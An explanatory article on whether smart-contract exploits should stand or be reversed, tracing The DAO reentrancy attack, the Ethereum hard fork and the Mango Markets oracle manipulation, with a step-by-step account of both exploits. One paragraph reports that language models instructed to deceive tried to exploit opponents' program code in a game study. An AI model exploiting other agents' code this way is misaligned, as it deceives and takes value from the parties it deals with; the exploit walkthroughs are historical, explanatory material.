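# Code is law versus external override when a transparent mechanism is exploited

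## Programs that hold money and the ways their results can be reversed

A smart contract is a program, stored on a blockchain, that holds assets and moves them automatically when its conditions are met. Anyone can read its code, which makes it a transparent mechanism, meaning one whose rules every participant can inspect before taking part. Occasionally someone finds an exploit, which is a move that the code permits but its makers did not intend, and that takes value from other participants. Calling a move an exploit does not imply that it was wrong or illegal. After an exploit, some people hold that the code was the whole agreement and its output is final. Others call for an external override, meaning any reversal, freeze, penalty or compensation from an authority outside the mechanism's own rules.

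The two best-known disputes of this kind concern The DAO, an investment fund that lost money to an exploit in 2016, and Mango Markets, a crypto trading platform where one trader's profits in 2022 led to a criminal prosecution in the United States. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) collects 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. In 601 of them, with total losses of about $9.6 billion, an emergency power over the system could in principle have helped. Someone used such a power in 130 incidents.

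### A loan without a banker

A contract that lends money against collateral, for example, sits on a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger of who owns what, copied across many computers and extended in batches of transactions called blocks. Validators check the transactions and add the blocks (on older chains, miners do this). On Ethereum, the blockchain that hosted The DAO, a validator must first deposit 32 ether, the chain's currency. The network can destroy some or all of that deposit if the validator cheats, for example by casting contradictory votes.

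Lenders put their money into a pool that the contract controls. A borrower sends the contract some tokens as collateral, and the contract releases a loan from the pool. Nobody knows who the borrower is, so the contract requires collateral worth more than the loan instead of a credit check. *DeFi lending* (Aramonte, Doerr and colleagues, 2022), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, gives typical figures of 120% of the loan at the start and a minimum of 110% after that. A loan of $1,000 needs $1,200 of collateral. If the collateral drops below $1,100, anyone may repay the lenders, seize the collateral and keep a share of what is left over, which gives outsiders a financial reason to collect debts that a bank would collect itself.

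The Ethereum project's guide *Introduction to smart contracts* makes the usual comparison between a smart contract and a vending machine. The right input produces a fixed output, and no person has to interpret or approve anything. Nobody can change the code after its creation unless its makers provided for that in advance.

The contract needs the current price of the collateral, which is not on the ledger. It cannot look the price up on a website, because every validator runs the same transaction and must get the same result. Collins explains in *Oracles* that if thousands of computers each fetched a moving price, they would get different answers and could no longer agree on the ledger. An oracle solves this by collecting outside information and writing it into the ledger, where every validator reads the same number. This requires trust in the oracle, because if the number is wrong, the contract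 still runs as written and produces the wrong loan.

Once the loan is in a block, it still has to become final, meaning that undoing the block would be prohibitively expensive. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds and groups these 12-second slots into epochs of 32. The loan is final once validators with at least two-thirds of all the deposited ether have voted for the stretch of chain that contains it, and then for the stretch after it, which takes roughly a quarter of an hour. According to *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, another of the project's guides, an attacker who wanted to revert a final block would have to sacrifice at least a third of all the deposited ether. Finality protects the record against hostile rewriting, but it has no bearing on whether the loan was fair.

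### A permitted move that nobody intended

Now suppose the collateral is an obscure token that trades at $1, and a borrower owns 1,200 of them. The contract's makers expected such a borrower to get $1,000. The borrower first buys the token heavily on the small exchange from which the oracle takes its price, pushing the price to $5. The oracle reports this price, so the contract values the collateral at $6,000 and lends $5,000. When the borrower stops buying, the price falls back to $1, and the pool is left with $1,200 of tokens against a debt of $5,000. No outsider will repay $5,000 for collateral worth $1,200. The borrower never repays the loan and gains $3,800, minus the cost of moving the price, while the lenders bear the loss.

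Every step met the contract's conditions, and the collateral was worth 120% of the loan at the price recorded in the ledger. The makers wanted collateral that would cover the debt, but the test they wrote only usually ensures this. In one real case, mentioned by Aramonte and colleagues, price manipulation on the lending platform Venus led to more than $100 million in credit losses. Other exploits, such as that of The DAO, rely on a mistake in the program itself and need no distorted price.

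Publishing a contract's code helps both lenders and exploiters. A careful lender can read the contract, see which oracle it relies on and decide to stay away. An exploiter can read the same code, copy the public ledger onto a private machine and rehearse the attack there at no risk. The exploiter has the advantage, because the lender has to be satisfied that the whole contract is sound, while the exploiter needs only one flaw. Most lenders also do not read the code and could not follow it if they did, which weakens any argument that participants consented to whatever the code allowed. The guide *Introduction to smart contracts* warns of "blind signing", where users approve transactions that they do not understand.

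Fixed code also means that a flaw stays open after people find it, unless the developers kept some way to intervene. The November 2025 exploit of Balancer, a trading protocol, was an unusually clear example. Its developers could pause some pools of money, but this power expired after a set period so that users would eventually not have to trust anyone. Elem and Talmon report that the exploit succeeded in the pools where the period had ended. In newer pools, the team could still pause trading and did so, which contained the loss.

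### Two meanings of "code is law"

The slogan "code is law" is older than smart contracts and originally meant something different from what it means in these disputes. Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, made it famous with a 1999 book. *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, his short essay on the book's theme, argues that software regulates online behaviour much as law does, because its design determines what people can and cannot do. One of his examples is a website that admits only adults. A digital certificate could prove only a visitor's age, or it could also reveal their name, address and profession. Whoever writes the certificate software decides how much privacy the visitor has. Lessig concluded that the public should have a say in such choices and should "interrogate the architecture of cyberspace as we interrogate the code of Congress".

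Blockchain users later took "code is law" to mean that whatever the code permits is legitimate and its result is final. The rest of this discussion uses the phrase in that sense unless it is attributed to Lessig. Lessig described how software works in society and called for outside scrutiny, whereas the later claim is about who has the right to decide and would rule out outside scrutiny of results. That claim does not follow from his thesis without a further argument, and his own reasoning counts against it.

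Smart contracts still made the second meaning attractive. Law mostly works after the event, through courts and police, but *Blockchain Technology as a Regulatory Technology* (De Filippi and Hassan, 2018) points out that code makes a breach difficult or impossible in the first place. *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (Hicks, 2022) draws a related distinction between regulative and constitutive rules. A speed limit is a regulative rule, since drivers can break it and may then be fined. A password requirement is a constitutive rule. Someone without the password doesn't really break it, but just fails to log in. The lending contract consists entirely of constitutive rules, so a borrower who offers too little collateral commits no offence and simply gets no loan. If these are the only rules that apply, a transaction that goes through cannot be misconduct.

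The question is therefore whether the code's rules are the only ones that apply, and the code cannot settle that. De Filippi and Hassan note that copy-protection software often blocks copies that copyright law expressly allows, such as those for teaching or parody, because programmers find these exceptions hard to express in code. Hicks, following the legal scholar Laurence Diver, adds that code, unlike law, has no procedure that makes a rule legitimate before it takes effect and no remedy for people the rule harms afterwards. A defender of finality could answer that the rules are legitimate because participants entered voluntarily, and that nobody promised them a remedy. The strength of that answer depends a good deal on how real a chance participants had to understand the code.

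### Who can reverse a result, and what they can reach

Four kinds of authority could try to help the lenders in the example, but they differ in what they can actually control. Escrow, in the last row, is money that a contract keeps locked until a condition is met.

| Who | How they act | What they can reach |
|---|---|---|
| The contract's own administrators | Pause the contract, freeze an account or replace the code, if the makers kept a key for this | The ledger, but only the part that their contract controls |
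| Validators or the wider community | Halt the chain, block an address or adopt a hard fork | The whole ledger |
| Courts and regulators | Fine, imprison or order repayment | The person, and the ledger only through people who hold keys |
| Agreed arbitrators | Rule on who receives disputed money | Funds held in escrow |

In the 52 interventions that Elem and Talmon could document best, small groups of administrators who held the keys typically contained the incident in about 30 minutes, while decisions by vote took days or weeks. Half an hour is still too slow to stop an exploit that finishes within a single block, though it may protect money that the exploiter has not reached yet. The companies that issue dollar-backed tokens have wider reach than the lending contract's administrators. They can usually freeze their tokens in anyone's account, so an exploiter who takes the loan in such tokens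 may be unable to move them. In January 2026 one of these companies, Tether, froze $182 million that it linked to Venezuela's state oil company.

Validators can act on the ledger as a whole. Elem and Talmon cite a survey of 166 blockchains in which 16 had a working function for freezing funds and another 19 could add one with fairly small changes. Where no such function exists, validators can still use a hard fork, a change to a blockchain's rules that old software rejects. Developers write a new version of the software with, for example, a rule that transfers the exploiter's coins to a refund account, and each operator decides whether to install it. From an agreed block onwards, the two versions record different owners for those coins. If some operators refuse the change, the blockchain splits into two chains that share a history up to that block. Gnosis Chain, a smaller relative of Ethereum,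 used a hard fork in December 2025 to recover $9.4 million that had been frozen after the Balancer exploit, a process that took about 30 days.

Finality doesn't protect against a hard fork, because a fork can reverse a result without erasing any final block. The old loan remains in the record, and a new rule moves the money again. The Ethereum project openly acknowledges in its guides that the software ultimately depends on human agreement. In the worst case described in *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, two conflicting histories both become final, and the community would have to agree off the chain on which to follow.

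A court cannot edit the ledger, but it can penalize a person who refuses to return the money, even years later and whatever the validators think. To do so, it needs a name and a defendant within its reach, and borrowers on these platforms appear only as cryptographic signatures. Arbitrators have the narrowest reach because they can award only money that the parties locked up in advance. In the lending example, they would be useful only if the contract held back every loan for a while in case of a dispute, which few borrowers would welcome.

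### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied a simplified version of this situation since before blockchains existed. A program equilibrium is an outcome of a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs, and no player could do better by submitting a different one. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If they choose directly, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both get 1. If each instead submits a program that cooperates when the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise, the programs match and both players get 3. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. Cooperation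 is therefore stable even in a game played once, without a court or a reputation to protect. Two such programs that behave alike but differ by one character would fail to cooperate, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies more robust programs that run their opponents' code to determine what it does.

All of this assumes that the programs' output takes effect. Tennenholtz remarked in passing that the computer running the programs need not be the authority that carries out the chosen moves. Someone else may control whether the payment follows the output, and if players expect an intervention, different programs may be worth submitting.

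People could build the thought experiment with smart contracts. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) sketches a shared contract to which each player submits a deposit and a fixed rule for responding to the others. The contract finds a set of actions consistent with all the rules and moves the money accordingly. The players could well be AI agents. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models wrote programs for repeated games of this type, and each model read its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Models instructed to deceive tried most often to exploit their opponent's code, but they did not score much better for it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) counts model weights, company bylaws and constitutions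 as "programs", provided that the other players can inspect them. An agent that hands its source code and a deposit to a shared mechanism is in much the same position as the lenders. Another agent may read that code, find a response that its designers overlooked and collect the deposit exactly as the rules provide, and somebody then has to decide whether it keeps the money.

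## The DAO exploit, the Ethereum hard fork and the Ethereum Classic split

In June 2016 someone took roughly 3.6 million ether from The DAO through calls that the fund's code allowed. Ethereum's users had to decide whether to let the result stand or override it. Within five weeks most of the network had adopted a hard fork that moved the ether to a refund contract. A minority kept to the old rules, and the chain split into Ethereum and Ethereum Classic.

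### A fund without managers

The DAO grew out of a fundraising plan by Slock.it, a German start-up that wanted to connect door locks to a blockchain. In *The History of the DAO and Lessons Learned*, Jentzsch (2016) describes how he and his colleagues at the company wrote a simple crowdfunding contract and then kept giving token buyers more power. In the final design, the token holders controlled all the money, and Slock.it would be only one of many firms asking them for funding. The company published the code, several people put copies of it on Ethereum, and the community picked one at random to become The DAO.

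The sale ran for 28 days from 30 April. One ether bought 100 DAO tokens at first and somewhat fewer later. Token holders could vote on investment proposals, and the contract would automatically pay out ether for any proposal that passed. DuPont (2017), in *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance*, gives the total raised as 11,994,260.98 ether, about 14% of all ether in existence, from an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 investors. Jentzsch says this was worth about $150 million at the time. DuPont's higher figure of $250 million fits the price that ether had reached by mid-June.

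The fund's website promised an organisation "operating solely with the steadfast iron will of unstoppable code", according to an archived copy quoted in Gerard's *The DAO*. The published terms stated that the terms of "The DAO Creation" were set out in the contract at a particular Ethereum address, and that every explanation in ordinary language was merely educational. If a description and the code conflicted, "The DAO's code controls". On paper, then, investors could not rely on the website's account of how the fund worked.

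Twelve volunteer curators, including Ethereum's inventor Vitalik Buterin, let the project use their names and were to screen proposals, but they could not stop or repair the contract. Investors who disagreed with the majority could leave only by calling a split function, which moved their share of the ether into a "child DAO" that ran the same code. The ether had to stay there for at least 27 days.

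In *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO*, published in late May, Mark, Zamfir and Sirer (2016) argued that the voting system discouraged people from voting against bad proposals and that investors who tried to split off were open to attack. They wanted the curators to hold back all proposals until these problems were fixed. In early June, programmers identified a separate coding error, common in Ethereum contracts, that let a caller withdraw the same money repeatedly. On 12 June, Slock.it's Stephen Tual announced that no DAO funds were at risk. The company was preparing a new version of the software, but according to DuPont, token holders had to approve the upgrade after a two-week review before the company could install it.

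### Paying out before updating the balance

The error was in the order of the steps in the split function. In simplified form, the function did this:

```
split(holder):
    share = tokens[holder] × ether per token
    send share to the holder's child DAO
    send the holder any reward due    # runs the holder's own program
    tokens[holder] = 0
```

An account on Ethereum can itself be a program, and a payment to such an account sets the program running. The attacker held DAO tokens in an account of this kind. Suppose the tokens entitled it to 100 ether:

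1. The attacker's program calls the split function, and The DAO sends 100 ether to the attacker's child DAO.
2. The DAO then pays the reward. The amount is almost nothing, but the payment starts the attacker's program again.
3. The program calls the split function a second time. The DAO has not yet reached the line that sets the token balance to zero, so its records still show the full balance, and it sends another 100 ether.
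4. The second call pays a reward too, which starts a third call, and so on.

Ethereum limits how deeply calls can nest, so one transaction could repeat the payment only about 30 times. The waiting calls would then finish and set the balance to zero, leaving the attacker with no tokens for another round. The attacker got around this by moving the tokens to a second account just before the calls finished. The calls then cleared an account that was already empty, and the attacker could start again with the same tokens. The payout didn't shrink as the fund emptied, because The DAO calculated it from totals it had recorded earlier for that split.

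If the function had set the balance to zero before sending anything, the second call would have found no tokens and paid nothing. Slock.it's planned update, which swapped two lines in the code that handled rewards, probably would not have prevented the exploit, although the video explainer *The DAO hack* (Junion, 2021) suggests that it would have. The new version would still have sent a reward of zero before clearing the token balance, and even a payment of zero starts the recipient's program. Each part of the code looked safe on its own, which helps to explain why so many reviewers missed the problem.

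### Six hours of withdrawals and four weeks of waiting

The attacker prepared by using an ordinary-looking proposal to split, number 59, entitled "Lonely, so Lonely", which nobody else joined. The withdrawals began on 17 June, after the compulsory week of debate, and stopped about six hours later for reasons that remain unclear. The amount taken is usually given as 3,641,694 ether, though DuPont gives 3,689,577. Either figure is about 30% of the fund and was worth between $40 million and $60 million, depending on the hour used for the price.

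*Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million* (Morris, 2016) reported that the price of ether fell from over $21 to about $13 in a day, which cut the total value of all ether by more than half a billion dollars. Most of that loss fell on people who owned ether but had put none of it into The DAO, and they would soon have a say in the response to the exploit.

The attacker could not yet spend the ether because it was in a child DAO, where the 27-day rule also applied. Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability*, pointed this out on the first day and assured readers that Ethereum itself was working properly. Without the delay, the attacker could have sold the ether within minutes, and any attempt to take it back would have harmed the buyers. The designers had written the rule for orderly exits, but it also gave everyone else about a month to organise.

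They began organising within hours, mostly over private chat channels. DuPont recounts that leading developers asked the major exchanges to stop trading ether. Some exchanges worried about panic and their duties to customers, but eventually agreed. The first external override was therefore a series of requests between people who knew each other.

Another group decided to empty The DAO before anyone else could. Alex van de Sande, an Ethereum developer, gathered a few colleagues under the name Robin Hood. Their first attempt failed because his internet connection dropped half an hour before the window closed. Some days later withdrawals resumed, apparently because someone was testing the method, and other attackers joined in. The group entered a split that was about to mature and used the same flaw as the original attacker. Large investors had given it six million tokens, and because each call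 paid out in proportion to the tokens held, it drained the fund faster than its rivals and secured 7.2 million ether. SiliconANGLE (2016) quotes van de Sande as saying that the members acted as individuals, without their employers' endorsement.

The rescue is hard to distinguish from the theft by the code alone. The Robin Hood group and the attacker made the same calls to the same function and received ether in the same way. If the code settles who owns what, the rescuers owned 7.2 million ether, and returning it was a gift. Most people saw a theft and a rescue because of what each side meant to do with the money, which the contract did not record.

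### The letter from "The Attacker"

On 18 June an open letter defending the withdrawals appeared. The full text is in a post by substance investor (2016) on the nettime mailing list. The writer claimed to have studied the code, found a "feature where splitting is rewarded with additional ether" and "rightfully claimed" 3,641,694 ether by using it. The writer quoted the clause that gave the code priority over any description and cited advice from an unnamed law firm that the action was legal in the United States. The writer also called any fork a seizure of legitimate property and threatened legal action against those who took part.

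The letter's writer may have had nothing to do with the exploit. A valid cryptographic signature would have shown that the writer controlled the attacker's account. But BitMEX's *AuDAOcity*, a market commentary from the following days, noted that the letter "was not properly signed", and Junion reports that people who checked the signature found it invalid. The letter is therefore poor evidence of what the attacker thought, but its argument rests on terms that The DAO had published and doesn't depend on who wrote it.

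The letter's claim that the repeated payment was an intentional feature, meant to encourage child DAOs, is plainly wrong, because Slock.it had spent the previous days discussing repeated withdrawals of this kind as a bug. The appeal to the terms is harder to dismiss, even though "The DAO Creation" could be read to mean only the sale of tokens and not everything the contract did afterwards. The clause also said that the code's functionality prevailed over descriptions of it, and the idea that splitting should pay each holder only once appeared only in descriptions, if it appeared at all.

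Emin Gün Sirer, a computer scientist who had co-written the call for a moratorium, doubted in Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* that the event counted as a hack, since nobody had written a specification of what The DAO was supposed to do. He also suspected that if the attacker had lost money by mistake, the developers would have kept it without hesitation. Yet in the same post he called the attacker a thief and said he expected miners to freeze the funds.

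### Why the freeze failed

The first formal plan was a soft fork, which tightens a blockchain's rules in a way that old software still accepts. Miners would refuse any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child DAOs, and a few approved accounts could later return the money to investors. No past transaction would change. Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, explained how miners could vote on the plan through the gas limit, a cap on computation per block that they can raise or lower slightly. The freeze would begin if the limit fell from about 4.7 million to 4 million or less by block 1,800,000, due around 30 June. Miners who didn't update their software would be counted as voting against the plan.

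On 28 June, two days before the deadline, Tjaden Hess, River Keefer and Sirer published a serious objection on the blog Hacking Distributed (2016). Ethereum charges a fee, called gas, for every step of computation, even if the transaction fails. The fee stops people from flooding the network with useless work. Under the soft fork, a miner would have to run a transaction to find out whether it touched The DAO and, if it did, discard it without collecting a fee.

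An attacker could therefore send a program that performed a million demanding calculations and called The DAO on its last line. Miners would run the calculations and receive no fee. Because they normally process the best-paying transactions first, the attacker could get priority by offering an enormous fee that nobody would ever collect. Miners could not reliably filter out such programs in advance, since there is no general way to determine what a program will do without running it. Hess and colleagues thought the original attacker had little to gain from this. They were more worried about vandals and about traders who had bet on a fall in ether's price.

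The Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that pays for much of the network's development, reacted the same day. Lange (2016), in *Security Alert*, rated both the likelihood and the severity of an attack as high and advised miners to vote against the soft fork. There was still time for another plan, since no one could withdraw the ether before 14 July. A follow-up post, Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016), argued that the weakness was not specific to The DAO and would affect any attempt by a majority of miners to exclude transactions based on what those transactions do when they run. On Ethereum at the time, a soft fork was therefore technically riskier than a hard fork, even though it was the milder intervention.

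Hess and colleagues estimate that the freeze would also have left investors with only 0.70 ether for each ether invested, because the attacker's share would have stayed locked up permanently. With no fork, they stood to lose between 30% and 100%, depending on the outcome of the contest over the child DAOs, while a hard fork could return nearly all of their ether.

### Who decided on the hard fork

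Wilcke (2016) wrote for the Foundation in *To fork or not to fork* on 15 July that neither the Foundation nor any other single body could make the decision. Geth, the Foundation's version of the Ethereum software, would contain both options, and a poll on the website Carbonvote would determine the default. The count was to take place at block 1,894,000. At that summer's block rate, this was about a day after the announcement and four days before the fork.

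Votes on Carbonvote were weighted by the amount of ether a voter held. Junion reports 87% in favour but does not give the turnout, so the figure is a share of the ether that voted, not of all ether or all users. The voters were also a different group from the DAO's investors. DAO tokens carried no votes, although many investors presumably owned other ether and could vote with that. Ether holders outside the fund also had a stake in the outcome, because the exploit had already cost them a good part of their savings and a thief with about 4% of the currency might cost them more.

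Gerard, a harsh critic of the project, stresses that several leading figures at the Foundation were curators of The DAO or had invested heavily in it. This is a fair reason to question the Foundation's neutrality. It doesn't show that the Foundation could have imposed the fork against the wishes of most miners and exchanges, but the Foundation did have considerable power because it wrote the software, picked the poll and set the default.

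Miners ultimately decided which chain would grow, and their choices depended on each other's. Members of the mining pool ethpool voted 65% against the fork, but the pool supported it because the other large pools had decided to do so and ethpool did not want to earn coins on a chain that might fail. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that roughly 85% of miners had moved to the new rules, but that figure included some who moved only because others did.

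### A transfer, not a rollback

The fork took effect on 20 July at block 1,920,000. Detrio (2017) describes it in *EIP-779*, Ethereum's technical document on the fork, as an "irregular state change". Unlike other hard forks, it did not change Ethereum's general rules. The new software listed The DAO, its children and some associated reserve accounts. At the start of that block, it moved all their ether to a new contract called WithdrawDAO, without a signature from any of the accounts' owners. To keep the two groups of miners apart, the software also required ten blocks, starting with that one, to carry the label "dao-hard-fork".

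About 12 million ether moved in this way. Anyone who sent DAO tokens to the new contract received one ether for every 100 tokens, and the curators received a separate sum for complicated cases, such as buyers who had paid the higher price late in the sale. CoinDesk's *DAO Stakeholders Begin Withdrawing Their Ethers* reported 1,188 withdrawals in the first six hours. Buterin's post of the same day put the amount returned at about 4.5 million ether. That averages several thousand ether per withdrawal, so large investors were evidently among the first to withdraw.

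Ethereum's chain still contains every block from the five weeks between the hack and the fork, including the ones with the attacker's withdrawals. Someone who sold a car for ether on 1 July still had the ether on 21 July. A rollback would have cancelled that sale and thousands of others, and would have been much harder to defend. Many accounts of the fork wrongly describe it as a rollback. Baronchelli (2021), for instance, writes in *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* that Ethereum returned to the point before the hack and that the fork invalidated everything that had happened since.

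The distinction does not remove the objection that the network's participants took ether from specific accounts that had obtained it in transactions valid under the rules. But the fork did little harm to bystanders, which was possible only because the 27-day rule had kept the ether in a handful of known accounts.

### The chain that was supposed to die

Supporters of the fork expected the old chain to disappear. It lost around 90% of its computers almost immediately, and took two days to return to its normal rate of block production. Miners are paid in the coins of the chain they work on, and at first nobody could sell the old chain's coins. A small group kept the chain going anyway because they believed a blockchain's history should not be changed, and called it Ethereum Classic.

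On 24 July, the exchange Poloniex listed the old chain's currency under the symbol ETC. Torpey, in *The Night Poloniex Listed Ethereum Classic*, counts this among the events that led to the chain's survival. Once ETC had a price, miners could profit from mining it, whatever they thought of The DAO. CoinDesk (2016) reported a price of about $0.66 that day, after a high near $6, while ether cost around $12. Bitfinex, another large exchange, followed. Its *Ethereum Classic Launch* (2016) promised to credit every customer who had owned ether at the moment of the fork with an equal amount of ETC.

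Nobody had to hand out these coins, because anyone with ether before the fork had the same balance on both chains afterwards. The outcome for the people involved in The DAO was more complicated:

| Holding before the fork | On Ethereum (ETH) | On Ethereum Classic (ETC) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ether outside The DAO | 1 ETH | 1 ETC |
| 100 DAO tokens | 1 ETH from the refund contract | A later refund out of what Robin Hood had rescued |
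| The attacker's child DAO | Nothing | About 3.6 million ETC |

Holders had duplicate balances on the two chains, and because transactions had the same format on both, a signed payment on one was also valid on the other. A buyer who received 10 ETC could copy the transaction to the other chain and collect the seller's 10 ETH as well. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) told users to separate their coins with a special contract before spending any. He also confirmed that the Foundation would devote its resources to the forked chain, which kept the name Ethereum.

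The attacker kept the stolen coins on the old chain, Ethereum Classic (ETC). Junion values them at around $7 million at early prices, and at the $0.66 per coin that CoinDesk recorded, they would have been worth about $2.4 million. The same number of ether would have sold for over $40 million. The fork therefore removed most of the attacker's gain, but it could not remove all of it as long as some people ran the old rules and others bought the coins.

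The money rescued by the Robin Hood group also existed on both chains. According to Junion, the group later sent 2.9 million ETC to Poloniex to exchange it for ether. About 14% was exchanged before Poloniex froze the rest and returned it, and the group then set up a refund contract on Ethereum Classic. So even on the chain that had rejected intervention, investors got money back because volunteers had used the exploit themselves and Poloniex had blocked their trade.

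### A regulator's report and the leftover ether

The US Securities and Exchange Commission published an investigation of The DAO on 25 July 2017. It found that DAO tokens were securities, the legal category that includes company shares. The SEC (2017) explained that whether something is a security depends on the economic realities of the transaction, whatever terms or technology the parties use. The finding concerned the sale of the tokens and did not settle who had been entitled to the ether. But it weakens the idea that The DAO's terms could make its code the only relevant rules, because a clause that binds investors to the code doesn't bind a regulator. By the SEC's reasoning, the sale had been subject to federal law from the start.

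In August 2016 the curators promised to give any ether in their care that was still unclaimed after 31 January 2017 to a non-profit for smart contract security, or to destroy it if no such body existed. CryptoSlate describes this promise as the moral basis for what was eventually done with the ether, but nothing was done for nine years. Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund* reports that about 75,000 ether remained unclaimed, from overpayments and other unusual cases, and that six volunteer curators looked after the keys informally while it grew in value.

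In early 2026 the curators announced that they would use the money, by then worth more than $220 million, to pay for security work on Ethereum. This was considerably more than all of The DAO was worth when its sale ended. Jaupi writes in *Ethereum OGs Bring The DAO back in $220 Million Security Initiative* that the curators plan to stake about 69,420 ether (deposit it with the network to earn a return) and spend the proceeds, along with some 4,600 ether from their own account. Part of the money remains reserved for the original investors. Griff Green, a former Slock.it employee who helped lead the rescue and now leads the new fund, told Unchained (2026) that people still contact him with claims.

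## The Mango Markets trades and the prosecution of Avraham Eisenberg

No court decided who was entitled to The DAO's ether, because the hard fork settled the matter in practice, but the Mango Markets exploit of October 2022 led to a criminal trial. Four days after taking more than $100 million from the platform, the trader Avraham Eisenberg identified himself on Twitter and said that everything he had done was legal. A New York jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in April 2024. In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned the whole verdict. He threw out two of the three convictions only because prosecutors had held the trial in the wrong place, so the ruling supports "code is law" less than it might appear to.

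### A platform that lent against unpaid winnings

Mango Markets opened in 2021 on Solana, a blockchain that competes with Ethereum. Its users could deposit crypto assets, trade them, and borrow other users' assets against the value of their own accounts. They could also trade perpetual futures, which are bets with no end date on an asset's price. When the price rises, the buyer, who is "long", gains and the seller, who is "short", loses the same amount. The reverse happens when it falls. Neither needs to own the asset.

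Mango counted the current, unpaid profit on a user's open bets toward how much the user could borrow. An oracle supplied the prices. It averaged the prices on three outside exchanges, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023), which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, later filed against Eisenberg.

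Users could trade MNGO, Mango's own token, which let holders vote on changes to the platform. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2023), Mango sold 500 million of these tokens to the public in August 2021 for about 14 cents each and set aside the proceeds, more than $70 million, as an insurance fund against losses from bankrupt accounts. By October 2022 MNGO was worth about 4 cents. So few people traded it that a modest purchase could move the price, yet Mango let users place very large bets on it.

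A council of seven, which included Mango's creators, could change the platform's software by majority vote without asking the other token holders.

### Both sides of the same bet

Eisenberg, who was in Puerto Rico, opened two anonymous accounts on Mango, A and B, and put about $5 million into each in USDC, a token designed to be worth one dollar. On 11 October, Account B sold Account A perpetual futures on 488,302,109 MNGO at $0.0382 each. The contracts were worth about $18.7 million and covered nearly as many tokens as were in circulation. Since Eisenberg held both sides, any gain in one account would be a loss in the other.

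At about 6:26 p.m. New York time, Eisenberg began buying MNGO on the three exchanges that fed the oracle. About 20 minutes later, the price had reached 13 cents on one exchange, 45 cents on another and 91 cents on the third. These prices average about 50 cents, and the price of the contracts on Mango peaked at 54 cents.

Buying the tokens cost him very little compared with what he stood to gain. The SEC counts purchases of just over 4.5 million tokens, less than 1% of the number he had bet on, which would have cost only about $4 million even at 91 cents each. The agency's list of his orders on one exchange shows how little trading there was. It includes a purchase of just 25 tokens at 45.5 cents each, about $11 in total.

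At a price of 54 cents, Account A had gained 50.18 cents on each of its 488 million contracts. The table shows the value of both accounts at three prices, ignoring any withdrawals or forced sales.

| Price of the contract | Account A (long) | Account B (short) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.0382, at the start | $5 million | $5 million |
| $0.54, at the peak | About $250 million | About −$240 million |
| $0.02, after the collapse | About −$4 million | About $14 million |

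Account B ran out of money once the price passed about 4.8 cents. Almost all of Account A's profit was therefore a claim on a bankrupt account, which Eisenberg also owned. Mango's software still accepted the profit as collateral, so he could borrow other users' bitcoin, ether and dollar tokens against it. The SEC puts the total at about $116 million in 19 withdrawals. The CFTC gives $114 million and describes it as virtually everything the platform had available to lend.

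In the court's account, Eisenberg then sold MNGO. As the price fell, his short position became profitable, and he borrowed against that too. More than $100 million left the platform in about half an hour. The SEC instead alleges that he began selling only after the price had dropped almost to where it started, which would mean that the price collapsed mainly because he had stopped buying. In either account, the long position brought in most of the money, since the short position was worth comparatively little even at 2 cents.

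The DAO had paid the attacker repeatedly because its programmers had put two steps in the wrong order. Mango's software had no such error. The oracle correctly averaged the prices at which people had traded, and the lending program correctly applied its formula to the result. Mango's mistake was letting anyone build such a large position in such an obscure token and then borrow against it. This makes it harder to call the exploit a malfunction, and gave Eisenberg a better argument than the DAO attacker had.

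His private messages were less helpful to him. On 5 October, in a chat that a journalist later published, he reportedly wrote that he was looking into a platform that might bring him "a 9 figure payday". He would take a long position, "make numba go up" and withdraw everything on the platform. He also saw a risk, because he didn't know how many sellers would appear once the price started to rise. Enough sellers would have kept the price low, and he could have lost money. The CFTC cites the messages as evidence of a plan. They show that he was taking a risk, as traders do, but also that he wanted to buy the tokens only to raise their price.

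### The vote to let him keep $47 million

On 12 October a majority of the council voted to halt the platform, and one of Mango's creators installed the code that shut it down. Token holders had no vote. Administrators can carry out this kind of external override quickly, but the money was already gone, and anything further depended on Eisenberg's cooperation.

Eisenberg offered to return about $51 million and keep roughly $65 million as a "bug bounty", a reward that software projects pay to people who report security flaws. Mango's bounty programme had published criteria that set the reward at 10% of the money at risk, up to $1 million, and excluded anyone who had already exploited the flaw, so he was owed nothing under them. After negotiations with members of the council, he proposed to return $67 million and keep $47 million.

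The token holders approved this second proposal on 13 October. In return for the money, they would give up any claims against Eisenberg, and would not pursue criminal investigations or try to freeze his funds. He then sent back about $67 million, and Mango added $25 million from its treasury to compensate users. Eisenberg had put about $10 million of his own money into the two accounts, so if he never recovered it, his gain was closer to $37 million, minus any loss on the tokens he had bought.

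The SEC uses the vote to argue that a few insiders controlled Mango. Holders of 9.46% of the tokens voted for the proposal and holders of 0.33% voted against it. Two council members who had taken part in the negotiations cast 53% of the votes. But without their 5.17% of the tokens, the proposal would still have passed with 4.29% in favour, far more than the opposition and above the 2% minimum in Mango's published rules.

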